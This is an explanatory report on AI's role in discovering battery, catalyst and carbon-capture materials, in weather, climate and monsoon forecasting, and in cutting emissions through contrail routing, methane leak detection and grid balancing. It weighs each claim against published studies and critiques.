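Researchers still have to make and test a new battery material, although it doesn't need clinical trials. Much of clean energy depends on this work. A battery's electrodes largely determine how much energy it stores and what it costs. Catalysts, which speed up chemical reactions, could make it cheaper to produce fuels without oil or gas. Carbon capture needs substances that take up carbon dioxide and later release it for storage. Pollution Online's *From Nanosheets To Pilot Plants* (2026) reports that many established capture processes use corrosive liquids that take a lot of energy to regenerate, so researchers are looking for solids that could replace them.

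### How AI searches for new crystals

Most AI searches look for crystals, solids whose atoms sit in a repeating pattern. A model first estimates the energy of a huge number of possible crystals. Researchers check the promising ones with density functional theory (DFT), a slower method that uses quantum mechanics to approximate a material's energy. A laboratory then tries to make the crystals that pass.

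A compound can break up if its atoms would have less energy in some other arrangement. Suppose chemists know two compounds of the elements A and B: A₃B, with an energy of −0.4 units per atom, and AB₃, with −0.6. An equal mixture of the two contains as many A atoms as B atoms and has an average energy of −0.5. A new compound AB would be stable at −0.55, but at −0.45 it could lose energy by breaking up into the other two. Researchers call the set of lowest-energy compounds and mixtures the convex hull, and they count a crystal as stable if it lies on the hull.

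Google DeepMind published the best-known search of this kind in November 2023. Its task-specific model, GNoME, started from about 69,000 materials in the Materials Project, a public database, according to *EmpireDB* (2024). GNoME proposed new crystals, partly by swapping elements in known ones. Researchers checked the most promising ones with DFT and used the results to train GNoME further.

The search produced 2.2 million structures with less energy than the known alternatives. Many of them compete with one another, so only 381,000 ended up on the new hull, bringing the total to 421,000 stable crystals. Axios' *An AI boost for developing new materials* (2023) reports that GNoME could also find crystals made of five or six elements after training on crystals with no more than four.

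These counts depend on the approximations in DFT. Aduru (2026), in *Chemistry-resolved disagreement between Materials Project-compatible PBE(+U) and r2SCAN stability verdicts*, examined 139,541 GNoME crystals that DeepMind's researchers had recalculated with a more advanced version of the method. About 13% of them no longer counted as stable. The share was 4% for one group of four-metal alloys and 31% for a group of four-element oxides containing metals such as manganese, nickel or cobalt. Many battery materials are oxides of this type, so the predictions are less certain than average where they could be especially useful. Aduru measured only how often the two methods disagree, not which one is right.

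### Are the predicted crystals new and useful?

Chemists raised the more basic objection that many of GNoME's crystals would never be useful even if the calculations were right. Cheetham and Seshadri (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?*, looked for compounds that were at once new, believable and useful, and found "scant evidence" of any. More than 41,000 of the 384,870 entries they analysed, or about 11%, contain highly radioactive elements such as actinium or plutonium. They also picked ten entries at random and matched each to a known crystal structure, usually a more symmetrical one.

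The symmetries differ because the calculations assume a temperature of absolute zero and give every atom a fixed place. Chemists make most crystals in hot furnaces, where similar atoms tend to swap places at random, producing what is called a disordered crystal. GNoME might list a compound in which terbium and samarium atoms occupy separate positions, but anyone who tried to make it would almost certainly get a random mixture, which may already be well known.

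Cheetham and Seshadri still called the work "an exciting advance" and thought the methods were promising. They preferred to call GNoME's results compounds, because chemists usually reserve the word "material" for a compound that has shown some use.

### The A-Lab and its critics

Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory built the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory, to make predicted crystals faster. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023) describe how it works in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*. Software trained on published experiments suggests up to five recipes for each target, and a second model chooses the temperature. Robots mix the powders, heat them, grind the product and measure how it scatters X-rays. Each crystal structure scatters them in a particular pattern, which AI models use to estimate what the sample contains. If the target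 makes up half the sample or less, another program proposes a new recipe that avoids reactions that have already failed to lead to the target.

The team first reported that the A-Lab had made 41 new compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days. Robert Palgrave of University College London soon questioned the X-ray analysis, and he and Leslie Schoop of Princeton University organised a full review. Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* that none of the compounds was new. They found at least one error in the analysis of 35 of the 36 products they counted as claimed full successes. In 18 cases, the proposed structure fitted the X-ray data very poorly. In 24, there was no evidence that the A-Lab had made the predicted ordered crystal rather than a known, disordered version of it.

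One target, Mg₃NiO₄, was a crystal with magnesium and nickel atoms in separate positions. That arrangement should produce an extra peak in the X-ray pattern at about 21 degrees, but the sample's pattern had none, so the A-Lab had probably made an ordinary mixture of magnesium oxide and nickel oxide, which chemists have studied for many years. Five other products were probably lead compounds that chemists had described in the 1980s.

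Gerbrand Ceder, who runs the A-Lab, replied in December 2023 with more data that he said confirmed the results. According to Chemistry World (2024), he accepted that a person could analyse the samples better but said the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could do.

About two years later *Nature* published a correction. Szymanski and colleagues, in their *Author Correction*, explain that they had meant the materials were "new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science". They removed one compound that had been in the training data by mistake. They also reanalysed the other 40 reported successes by hand, confirmed 36 and judged four inconclusive. The corrected result is 36 successes out of 57 targets, or 63%. (The critics' 36 products are a different set.)

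Part of the remaining disagreement is about what counts as a success. Szymanski and colleagues count a partly disordered version of the target as a success, but their critics may regard it as a known compound. The critics were largely right about discovery, and the correction no longer claims that the products were new to science.

The A-Lab did show that robots can choose and carry out recipes for more than two weeks. It tried 353 recipes, and 30% of them produced their target. It failed to make 17 of its 57 targets, 11 of them because the reactions were too slow. The team made two of these by regrinding the samples by hand and heating them to higher temperatures. Szymanski and colleagues saw no clear link between a crystal's predicted stability and whether the A-Lab made it, so chemists would need more than better stability predictions to know which crystals they can make.

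### The productivity study that MIT disowned

In November 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student in economics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), posted a paper that seemed to measure how much AI speeds up materials research. He claimed to have data on more than 1,000 researchers at a US company. Teams with an AI tool supposedly discovered 44% more materials, filed 39% more patents and produced 17% more product innovations than teams without it, according to The Decoder.

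The paper spread widely before any journal had accepted it. Futurism reports that The Wall Street Journal, *Nature* and The Atlantic covered the findings. Stanford's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct* lists a Congressional Research Service report on AI at work among the documents related to the case, which suggests that the study also reached people who advise the US Congress.

MIT disowned the paper on 16 May 2025 after a confidential review. MIT's *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) states that the university has "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". MIT asked for the paper to be withdrawn and said that the author was no longer at the university. Citing privacy law, it did not explain what was wrong with the data. The economists Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, whom the paper had thanked in a footnote, said that nobody should rely on the findings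 in academic or public discussion.

The figures still appear in articles published before the statement. Quanta Magazine's *What Happens When AI Starts To Ask the Questions?* (2025) now begins with an editor's note about the study, but not every article that cited it will have one. A striking productivity figure is therefore worth tracing to the original study to check whether that study still stands.

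Toner-Rodgers did not name the company, so readers could not check its records. The economists who studied AlphaFold counted structures in a public archive, so other researchers can repeat the count. The value of a 44% increase in "new materials" also depends on what the term means. It could mean a computer prediction, a sample made in a lab or something a factory uses, and an increase in predictions would be worth far less than the same increase in products.

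MIT's decision means we can't use this study to judge whether AI helps companies find materials, or by how much. The decision is not evidence that AI fails to help.

### Automated laboratories and start-ups in 2026

By June 2026 the A-Lab was running experiments roughly 100 times as fast as a human researcher, according to Sisson (2026), in *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed*. An AI agent now interprets the results and proposes the next experiments, and the robots also measure how well battery materials conduct ions. When a rack jams at night, a graduate student gets an alert and tries to fix it remotely. There is no sign that the lab also finds useful materials 100 times as often, and people still have to verify its results.

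Mistakes can also waste more work when research moves faster. Jeannot (2026) warns in *The Industrialization of Research* that errors can compound in automated systems where each result feeds into the next step. For instance, a laboratory that mistook a known compound for a new one might spend days improving its recipe.

Catalysts seem well suited to automation because robots can repeat a reaction many times with small changes and measure the products. NC State's *Self-Driving Chemistry Lab Discovers Catalysts That Can Switch Products on Demand* (2026) describes a laboratory that can search hundreds of recipes and reaction conditions by itself. In October the US Department of Energy announced funding for another autonomous catalyst discovery project, which SLAC (2026), a national laboratory in California, will lead. The project builds on an existing effort to develop new fuels and valuable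 chemicals, according to Caltech's *DOE Funds AI-Driven Catalyst Discovery Project as Part of Genesis Mission* (2026). The new project is too recent to have produced results.

Private investors are also spending heavily. Liam Fedus, a co-creator of ChatGPT, and Ekin Dogus Cubuk, who led the work on GNoME, founded Periodic Labs in 2025. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that the company raised $300 million that year. According to Contrary Research, its first laboratory makes materials from powders, and the company's main goal is a superconductor that works at high temperatures. Superconductors carry electricity without loss, but existing ones must be kept very cold.

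The British company CuspAI raised $450 million at a valuation of $2.6 billion and has more than 45 partners, according to *CuspAI signs up Nvidia and Meta for AI materials push* (Dina, 2026). These sums show that investors expect results, but CuspAI does not appear to have announced a material already in commercial use.

General-purpose models can propose materials too, but they have trouble finding ones that a chemist could make. Discovered Materials' *Material Discovery Bench* tests whether they can find electrical insulators that would carry heat out of computer chips. The seven models averaged between 1.3 and 4 candidates per run that passed the computer checks. Only one candidate, from GPT-5.6 Sol, had a plausible synthesis route. The benchmark tests for chip materials, but battery materials also have to be ones that chemists can make. Newer models may do better.

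### Batteries and carbon capture

Battery researchers have started to search GNoME's crystals for cathodes, the positive electrodes that take in lithium or similar ions as a battery discharges. *Screening novel cathode materials from the Energy-GNoME database* (2025) used a fast AI model of the forces between atoms to narrow down the candidates, then checked them with DFT. This can save laboratories from testing hopeless compounds, but both steps are done on a computer, so the result is a list of promising cathodes that still need laboratory tests.

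Many searches for carbon capture materials focus on metal-organic frameworks (MOFs), cage-like crystals with tiny pores that can hold gases. Chemists have made more than 100,000 of them, and millions more are possible, according to Pollution Online's *New Material Developed At Oregon State Provides Boost To Carbon Capture Technologies* (2026). That is too many to test by hand, so the search is well suited to AI. In 2023 Meta and Georgia Tech released OpenDAC, a free dataset of DFT calculations of how strongly carbon dioxide and water attach to thousands of MOFs. Researchers can use it to train models that estimate this much faster.

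Water is included because it often fills the pores that are meant for carbon dioxide, so a MOF that looks excellent in dry gas may fail in a factory chimney. In 2026, chemists at Oregon State University reported a MOF that steers water and carbon dioxide into different parts of its pores. Their announcement does not credit AI with the discovery, so it is better evidence of what a capture material has to do than of what AI can find.

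### From prediction to product

As of December 2026, no battery, catalyst or carbon capture material that AI first proposed is known to be in commercial use. There could be exceptions, since companies often keep their formulas secret. AI may also have helped improve products that people invented.

Making the compounds is the first obstacle. *From prediction to realization* contrasts the millions of stable structures that AI has identified with the several hundred that laboratories had made when the predictions were published. In its early work, the A-Lab tried to make 57 compounds in 17 days. At that rate, it would need more than 300 years to try all 381,000 of GNoME's new crystals. A laboratory 100 times as fast would still need about three years, and many of the powders it produced would have no known use.

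The next obstacle is performance, and a material usually has to meet several requirements at once. A solid for carbon capture must hold a lot of carbon dioxide, absorb it quickly, release it with little heat, last for years and be cheap to produce in bulk. Failing any one of these requirements can rule it out. A model that predicts only how strongly carbon dioxide attaches to a MOF does not cover most of them.

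Even when AI finds a material quickly, measuring its durability takes time. If a battery has to survive 1,000 cycles of charging and discharging, and each cycle takes six hours, the test lasts 250 days. Robots can test hundreds of batteries at once, which helps to find the best one, but each test still takes 250 days. Researchers can shorten the wait by testing at higher temperatures or predicting a battery's lifetime from its first few cycles, if those results match normal use.

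Manufacturers then have to produce the material in bulk. The A-Lab makes several grams at a time, enough for a test device, but a factory might need tonnes. A recipe that works in a small crucible may fail in a large furnace because the ingredients heat unevenly, and an ingredient that is cheap in small amounts may be too scarce to buy by the tonne.

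## Weather forecasting and climate modelling

Weather forecasters find out within days whether a prediction was right, whereas testing a new drug or battery material can take years. They also have decades of public records to train models on. Both advantages help explain why AI has entered daily use faster in forecasting than in most sciences. The first competitive systems, such as FourCastNet, Pangu-Weather and GraphCast, appeared in 2022 and 2023, and by 2025 Europe's main forecasting centre was issuing AI forecasts every day.

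### How a conventional forecast works

A conventional forecast starts with an estimate of the current state of the atmosphere. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), an intergovernmental organisation, makes this estimate by combining measurements from satellites, weather stations and aircraft with a recent short-range forecast (ECMWF, *From observations to forecasts*, 2026). The short-range forecast fills the gaps between the measurements, which in turn correct the forecast.

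A computer then applies equations for motion, heat and moisture to each cell of air in the model's grid. Suppose a cell is 10 km wide, the wind blows at 10 metres per second, and the air in the next cell upwind is 2°C colder. In five minutes the air moves 3 km, so colder air replaces 30% of the air in the cell and the cell's average temperature falls by about 0.6°C. The computer repeats such calculations for every cell, a few minutes of weather at a time, until the forecast reaches day ten.

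Smaller cells give a more detailed forecast but require far more computing. Halving their width means four times as many cells over the same area and about twice as many time steps, so the model needs roughly eight times as much computing. Forecasters also run the model many times from slightly different starting points to produce a set of forecasts called an ensemble. If 15 of 50 forecasts predict rain, the chance of rain is about 30%.

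### How a learned model works

A learned model is a neural network that predicts the next state of the atmosphere without solving these equations. During training, developers give it the weather at one time and have it predict the weather six hours later. They compare the prediction with what happened, adjust the network to reduce the error, and repeat this many times.

Most of these models learn from ERA5, a free global record of past weather. ECMWF produces it for the European Union by combining old observations with a single physics-based weather model. Learned models therefore still depend on physics-based ones for their training data, and usually for their starting point as well. ECMWF trained its own AI model, AIFS, on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2018 and then on its operational analyses, according to *MAUSAM* (2025). Those 40 years of ERA5 data contain about 58,000 six-hour steps. A successor,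 ERA6, will cover more than 75 years, and ECMWF expects to publish the first data towards the end of 2027, according to *ERA6 reanalysis is in production* (2026).

AIFS predicts the weather six hours ahead, then uses that prediction to predict the next six hours, so a ten-day forecast takes 40 predictions. Any error carries over into later predictions. In an invented example, a temperature error that starts at 0.3°C and grows by 5% at each step reaches about 2.1°C after 40 steps. Errors grow in physics-based forecasts too, because the atmosphere amplifies small differences. But a learned model can also drift into states unlike any in its training data, where its predictions are less reliable. Developers can reduce this problem by training the model on several steps in a row.

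Many early models also blurred their forecasts, because developers trained them to minimise the average squared error. If a storm is equally likely to pass north or south of a city, the forecast with the lowest expected error is moderate wind on both sides, which will not happen. Newer models can produce an ensemble of distinct, realistic forecasts.

### Accuracy, speed and energy

AIFS, ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model, became operational on 25 February 2025 and runs alongside ECMWF's physics-based system (*An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS*, 2025). *Beyond Resolution* (2025) reports that a version producing an ensemble of 51 forecasts followed in July. AIFS beats leading physics-based models by up to 20% on many measures, including tropical cyclone tracks, according to the University of Chicago's *Artificial intelligence is helping Indian farmers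 adapt to climate change*.

AIFS can also forecast ocean waves. *Representing the Surface Ocean in ECMWF's data-driven forecasting system AIFS* (2026) finds that a version trained on wave data predicts wave height with about 10% less error than the centre's conventional system. This is a gain of roughly a day, so a five-day forecast is about as good as the conventional system's four-day forecast.

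*AI and physics-based weather forecasting* (Kocsis and Baran, 2026) reports that the AIFS ensemble produces forecasts ten times faster than the physics-based system and uses about a thousandth of the energy. The energy comparison excludes training the model and estimating the current weather. As long as ECMWF runs both systems, AIFS slightly increases the centre's energy use.

Google released WeatherNext 2 in November 2025. According to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind presents the next generation of weather AI*, it does in under a minute on a single chip what would take a physics-based system hours on a supercomputer. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) tested the model on temperatures over land in 2022. Its three-day forecasts scored 25% better than those of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on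 a standard measure of error for probability forecasts.

However, forecasting centres rarely use the raw output of a physics-based model. They first correct its usual errors statistically, and a simple correction of this kind improved the physics-based score by 14%. WeatherNext 2 was about 13% better than the corrected forecasts, a figure closer to what a centre would gain by switching.

Google's newest model, WeatherNext 3, came out on 3 September 2026. It makes a new forecast every hour and predicts temperature on a 5 km grid, compared with 25 km for its predecessor. Google's *Introducing WeatherNext 3, our most advanced and accurate global weather AI model* (2026) reports that its rainfall forecasts score up to 60% better than baseline forecasts when checked against a NASA satellite dataset, but only 10% better against rain gauges. Google also used that dataset to train the model, so the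 rain gauges are probably the better test. The announcement gives no figure for energy use.

Developers are also trying to rely less on conventional models. WeatherNext 3 takes in live satellite images, and in November 2026 ECMWF described an experimental AI system that makes real-time forecasts directly from observations. On 4 December ECMWF presented an experimental version of AIFS that forecasts up to six weeks ahead (Snell, 2026, *AIFS-SUBS*).

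### Record-breaking weather

A model can score very well on average and still fail on rare, dangerous events. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compared the AI models GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi with ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based forecast. The comparison covered heat, cold and wind in 2018 and 2020 that broke the local record for the month, going back to 1979. There were 162,751 heat records in 2020 alone, although one heatwave can break records in many grid cells.

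The physics-based forecast was more accurate for all three types of record at almost every lead time (how far ahead a forecast looks). The AI models tended to predict temperatures that were too mild, and their errors were larger when the weather broke the record by a wider margin. Zhang and colleagues think this is because the models interpolate between past weather patterns. Physical equations still apply when the temperature is higher than any previously recorded.

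Wessel and colleagues consider this comparison unfair because the AI models are meant to predict the average of the possible outcomes, while the physics-based forecast simulates one possible outcome. Suppose the record is 39°C and tomorrow's temperature is equally likely to be 36°C or 40°C. A perfect forecast of the average would be 38°C, so it would never predict a record. A single simulation that picks one of the two temperatures at random would correctly predict half of the records, although it contains less information about the odds.

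They therefore compared ensembles using the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). Lower scores are better. If a record occurs, a forecast of 70% scores 0.09 and a forecast of 30% scores 0.49. For record heat three days ahead, WeatherNext 2 scored 24% better than the physics-based ensemble. Depending on the lead time, 39–45% of heat records were hotter than every forecast in the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9–17% for WeatherNext 2.

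These results depend partly on which data the forecasts are checked against. The main test used ECMWF's own estimates of the weather. When checked against ERA5 instead, the AI models had a worse Brier score for records than the physics-based ensemble at some lead times. Against measurements from 5,778 weather stations, the AI models did better again, but by a smaller margin. About half of the station records (50–52%) were hotter than every AI forecast, while 62–63% were hotter than every forecast in the physics-based ensemble.

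*Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) gives some support to the AI models that Zhang and colleagues criticised. It estimates how accurate single forecasts could be after ideal statistical correction, and finds that GraphCast outperforms the physics-based forecast on record-breaking events. Overall, AI ensembles now seem better for record heat, but a single uncorrected AI forecast is likely to be too mild. It is less clear which approach is better for extreme rain or the strongest tropical cyclones, because Wessel and colleagues tested only temperature in a single year.

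### From weather to climate

A weather forecast predicts what will happen on particular days, such as whether it will rain in Paris on Thursday. A climate model estimates what is typical over decades, such as how often it will rain in Paris in the 2070s. This estimate depends much less on today's weather than on greenhouse gases, oceans and ice, and unlike a weather forecast, it cannot be checked within a week.

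Tiny errors also matter more in long simulations. Simulating 50 years in six-hour steps takes about 73,000 predictions. If each one made the simulated world 0.0001°C too warm, and nothing corrected the drift, the total error would be about 7°C, far more than the warming the model is supposed to estimate.

Even a stable model may fail in a warmer world. Its training data contain no examples of an atmosphere with twice as much carbon dioxide as today, and the patterns it learned may not hold there. For instance, it might learn how clouds respond to warm sea water in today's climate, but clouds could respond differently once the air above is warmer too. Zhang and colleagues also point out that the AI weather models they tested do not explicitly enforce physical constraints such as energy balance. Good forecasts of record heat are encouraging but do not show that a model would work in a much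 warmer world, because record-breaking days still occur in a mostly familiar climate.

Hybrid models keep some of the physics. NeuralGCM, which Google developed with ECMWF, uses equations for the large-scale movement of air and neural networks for processes too small for its grid, such as cloud formation. According to the University of Chicago, it reproduced temperatures over a past 40-year period more accurately than traditional atmospheric models. That test was easier than predicting the future, because the developers gave it the observed sea surface temperatures, which already reflect much of the warming. When they published the model in 2024, they acknowledged that it does not extrapolate to substantially different future climates.

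Emulators learn from the output of a physics-based climate model rather than from past weather. Such a model can simulate much warmer worlds. Once trained, an emulator runs far faster than the climate model, so researchers can explore many more scenarios.

The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, tested this approach in 2024 with ACE2-SOM, an emulator trained on simulations with several levels of carbon dioxide. The emulator accurately reproduced the patterns of warming and rainfall once the climate had settled, even at a level left out of the training data. But when the researchers suddenly quadrupled the carbon dioxide, the simulated atmosphere changed unrealistically fast and violated conservation of energy. An emulator can also reproduce the errors of the climate model it was trained on, so its projections need less computing but are not necessarily more accurate.

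### Monsoon forecasts for Indian farmers

Many Indian farmers need to know when steady rain will begin. If they plant after an early shower and a dry spell follows, the crop may fail. Before 2025, they could get a forecast of the monsoon's arrival in Kerala, in the far south, several weeks ahead, but that date is a poor guide to when the rains start elsewhere. Local forecasts covered only the next few days.

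In 2025 India's agriculture ministry sent local forecasts, up to four weeks ahead, to about 38 million farmers in 13 states. The University of Chicago led the research, with scientists from two Indian institutes and the University of California, Berkeley. The researchers tested seven models on nearly 60 past monsoon seasons and chose NeuralGCM and AIFS. AIM for Scale, an initiative backed by the Gates Foundation and the United Arab Emirates, paid part of the cost, and the ministry used its own text-message service. This public and charitable support helped to deliver a service that a company might have struggled to charge for. The messages went out between May and July, only months after AIFS became operational in February.

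The AI models were not good enough on their own for forecasts more than a week ahead. Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues (2026) argue in *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making* that a forecast is useful only if it improves on what farmers already know. In one region, for example, historical dates give only a 9% chance that the rains will start in the week after 26 June, because they have usually started by then. A farmer who can see that they have not started should put the chance at about 42%. The two figures imply that the rains start after 26 June in only about 21% of years, since 9% is about 42% of 21%.

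The researchers combined this type of calculation, based on 124 years of rain-gauge data, with rainfall predictions from the two AI models. They let the weight given to each source vary with how far ahead the forecast looked. For 2000–2024, the combined forecast's Brier score one week ahead was about 15% better than that of the farmer's updated estimate. The advantage shrank at longer lead times but lasted for all four weeks.

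The 2025 season was a good test because it was unusual. The monsoon reached the Indian mainland on 24 May, eight days early, but stalled five days later for more than two weeks. The forecasts predicted the pause, and their Brier score was about 20% better than that of historical dates alone. This was partly because historical dates were a worse guide than usual that year, while Aitken and colleagues found that the forecasts were about as accurate as in a typical year.

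The forecasts were still coarse. Each covered an area roughly 200 km across and gave the chance of rain starting in a particular week, not on a particular day. Some also came too late. In seven areas, the rains had started, by the researchers' definition, before any message went out.

Many farmers who received the messages seem to have acted on them. In telephone surveys in the states of Madhya Pradesh and Bihar, 31–52% of farmers said they had adjusted their planting decisions, mostly how they prepared the land and when they sowed, according to IANS's *Govt deploys AI tools to improve crop productivity, farmer livelihoods*. The surveys did not include a similar group of farmers who received no message, so it is unclear how many would have made these changes anyway.

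An earlier experiment in about 250 villages provides better evidence that such forecasts can help. The University of Chicago reports that farmers in the state of Telangana who received a monsoon forecast a month ahead adjusted their investments to it, saving substantial amounts and avoiding losses. That forecast was different from the one in the 2025 messages.

The value of the 2025 messages is much less certain. The economist Michael Kremer, who helps to lead the Chicago initiative, says that AI weather forecasts are likely to generate more than $100 for farmers per dollar of government spending, but this is an expectation rather than a measured result. Profits from one season would not show the messages' full value, because forecasts also help farmers to avoid risks. Aitken and colleagues give the example of a farmer who buys drought-resistant seeds because of a forecast. If the drought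 doesn't come, the harvest may be smaller than with ordinary seeds, but the protection could still have been worth having.

In May 2026 the India Meteorological Department launched its own AI-based forecasts of the monsoon's progress. *IMD Launches AI Monsoon Forecast Model* (Mukherjee, 2026) reports that they come out every Wednesday and cover 3,196 blocks (small administrative areas) in 15 states and one union territory. A government minister put the margin of error at about four days, according to Outlook Business. No independent evaluation of these forecasts appears to have been published yet.

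Sangomla (2026), in *Monsoon 2026 has arrived, but India's rain season begins under El Niño*, reports that the 2026 monsoon reached Kerala late, although the department had predicted that it would come five days early. That prediction was separate from the new block-level forecasts, so it does not show how well they worked. Saha, Prasanna and Ravikanth (2026), in *When the rains miss 'Ashar'*, write that the delay and erratic rain in June left small farmers less time to sow, and that weak local advice added to the problem.

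Other countries may soon use similar forecasts. *India's AI monsoon predictions inspire investment* reports plans, made after the 2025 season, to introduce NeuralGCM in 30 countries within two years. Because AI weather models can run on desktop computers, national weather services could make their own forecasts without buying a supercomputer. They would still need good local rainfall records to check the forecasts, and a way to get the forecasts to farmers before planting.

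## Cutting emissions, and the energy AI itself uses

Besides helping farmers adapt, AI can help cut emissions, for instance by finding gas leaks or rerouting aircraft. But the data centres that run AI use a growing amount of electricity, and generating it often releases carbon dioxide. Researchers have measured some of the benefits in trials, but the largest figures for how much AI could cut emissions are projections.

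### Routing aircraft to avoid contrails

Contrails are white trails that form when water vapour condenses on soot from aircraft engines and freezes. Most soon vanish, but in very cold, moist air they can spread into thin cloud that lasts for hours and traps heat. By day this cloud also reflects sunlight, so it may have little effect or even cool the Earth, but at night it only warms. Researchers estimate that contrail cloud is the largest single part of aviation's warming, and that a small minority of flights cause most of the contrail warming.

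An airline could prevent much of this warming by flying some aircraft slightly higher or lower, if it knew where contrails would form. Google trained a task-specific model on satellite images of contrails. The model uses an ordinary weather forecast to estimate the chance of a visible contrail at each point along a route.

*Efficacy of Scalable Airline-led Contrail Avoidance* (Sankar, Dean and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with American Airlines from January to May 2025. The trial covered mostly night flights from the United States to Europe. Every two or three weeks, the researchers randomly assigned each route to a treatment or control group. They included only flights whose forecast contrail warming was equivalent to at least 10 tonnes of carbon dioxide.

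For flights in the treatment group, the planning software offered dispatchers (the staff who plan flights) an extra route that took contrails into account. Dispatchers could ignore it. After the trial, a program matched satellite images to flight paths to find out which aircraft had left contrails.

The 1,232 treatment flights left contrails along 5.3% of the distance they flew, compared with 5.9% for the 1,172 control flights. Adjusted for aircraft type, the reduction was 11.6% (95% confidence interval 2.1% to 20.3%). Dispatchers chose the contrail-avoiding route for only 190 of the 1,232 treatment flights, and only 112 flew it as planned. Those 112 flights had a contrail rate 62% below the control group's.

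The 62% may overstate the effect of the contrail routes, since the 112 flights were not a random sample. Dispatchers said they used these routes less when they were busy, which often happens in bad weather. When Sankar and colleagues compared the 112 flights with ordinary plans for the same journeys, the forecast reduction was 49%.

The 190 flights account for only about half of the 11.6%, even if the new routes caused their whole difference from the control group. The other treatment flights had ordinary plans but also left slightly fewer contrails than the control group, probably because of chance differences in routes or weather.

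The trial's estimated saving was roughly equivalent to 2,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide, or 900 tonnes if only the 190 flights count. The treatment flights covered about 5.3 million km within the satellite's view, and their estimated warming was 1.28 million joules lower per metre flown, or about 6.8 × 10¹⁵ joules in total. Sankar and colleagues treat 3.36 × 10¹² joules as equivalent to one tonne of carbon dioxide. Scientists still disagree about this conversion, because contrails last for hours and carbon dioxide for centuries.

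Burning extra fuel to avoid contrails would cancel some of the benefit. The trial found no significant increase in fuel use among flights with contrail plans, but it was too small to detect the 0.1–0.2% increase across an airline's flights that simulations suggest. Many of the researchers work for Google, American Airlines or the company that makes the planning software.

Contrail avoidance is still at the trial stage. American Airlines pilots cut contrails by 54% on 70 test flights, according to Google's *How AI is helping airlines mitigate the climate impact of contrails*. In a later trial with Cathay Pacific, more than 80 flights followed avoidance routes, according to Google's *Our new contrail avoidance trial in Asia-Pacific*. The Aerospace Technology Institute's *Operation Blue Skies Takes Off* describes another trial, which takes place over the ocean and involves air traffic controllers.

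The main obstacle in the American Airlines trial was getting people to use the routes. Dispatchers and crews disliked changing altitude mid-flight, and the software showed the contrail zones only from above, so dispatchers could not easily see why a route changed altitude. Better software could fix that, but airlines would still need a reason to prioritize avoiding contrails.

### Finding methane leaks from space

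Methane, the main component of natural gas, causes about 30 times as much warming per tonne as carbon dioxide over a century. It is invisible but absorbs certain wavelengths of infrared light. EMIT, a NASA instrument on the International Space Station, measures sunlight reflected from the ground at many wavelengths. A methane plume shows up where the wavelengths methane absorbs are unusually weak. Some types of ground look similar, so analysts have to check the images. AI can show them where to look first.

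NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory has used an automatic system to detect trace gas plumes since 1 January 2026. *Fully Automatic Trace Gas Plume Detection* (2026) reports that the system processes all the images EMIT collects each day and sends the strongest detections to analysts. Previously, some images waited more than a month before an analyst saw them. On 24 February, the new system found a very large leak in an image taken three days earlier.

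Finding a leak cuts emissions only if someone repairs it. The United Nations' MARS service alerts governments and companies to large leaks. *Operational machine learning for remote spectroscopic detection of CH4 point sources* (2025) describes four cases in which MARS alerts led to action. At an oil field in Libya, wind had blown out a flare meant to burn off gas. The AI model detected the escaping methane, and the operator relit the flare on 6 June 2025.

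In the other cases, in Argentina, Oman and Azerbaijan, the researchers ran the model on archived images to see whether it could detect the leaks and confirm that they had stopped. So only the Libyan case shows the model finding a new leak that the operator then dealt with.

These studies do not give a total for the methane saved, but a hypothetical example shows how large the effect could be. If a leak releases one tonne of methane an hour and AI helps the operator repair it 30 days sooner, that saves 720 tonnes of methane, equivalent to about 21,600 tonnes of carbon dioxide. This is more than ten times the saving from the whole contrail trial. The estimate should include only the time AI saves, because someone might have found the leak later anyway.

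### Balancing power grids

Grid operators have to match electricity supply to demand at every moment. Because the wind may be weaker than forecast, they keep other power stations ready, often ones that burn gas. If there is more wind power than the grid can use, they have to switch some turbines off. Suppose an operator keeps a reserve of twice its typical forecast error. If that error falls from 100 to 85 megawatts, the reserve can shrink from 200 to 170.

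The International Energy Agency (IEA) report *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (Spencer and Singh, 2026) describes a forecasting model in Chile that is up to 15% more accurate than earlier industry standards and has helped the grid use more wind power. AI can also adjust electricity demand. One system controls heating, ventilation and air conditioning in 250,000 buildings across eight European countries, and can change demand by two gigawatts, about the output of two large power stations.

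Neither example includes a figure for avoided emissions. Two gigawatts is a rate of electricity use, so the emissions avoided depend on how long the change lasts and which power stations reduce their output. A building that delays its heating by an hour may use just as much electricity later. These systems are in commercial use, but Spencer and Singh note that most successes with AI in the energy sector are still individual cases rather than changes to whole systems.

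### Estimates of what AI could save by 2035

The best-known estimate, from the IEA's *Energy and AI* (2025), is that existing uses of AI could avoid 1,400 million tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions in industry, transport and buildings in 2035. That would be about 4% of the energy sector's emissions that year. The estimate excludes discoveries that AI might help to make, such as better battery materials.

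The IEA took savings from real cases and estimated the effect of using the same tools across whole sectors. For example, better routes or driving can cut a vehicle's fuel use by 5–10%, and the IEA assumed that 50–70% of road freight would adopt such tools, depending on the country. Multiplying these figures gives a rough saving of 2.5–7% of all road freight fuel. If only 10% of freight adopted the same tools, the saving would be 0.5–1%.

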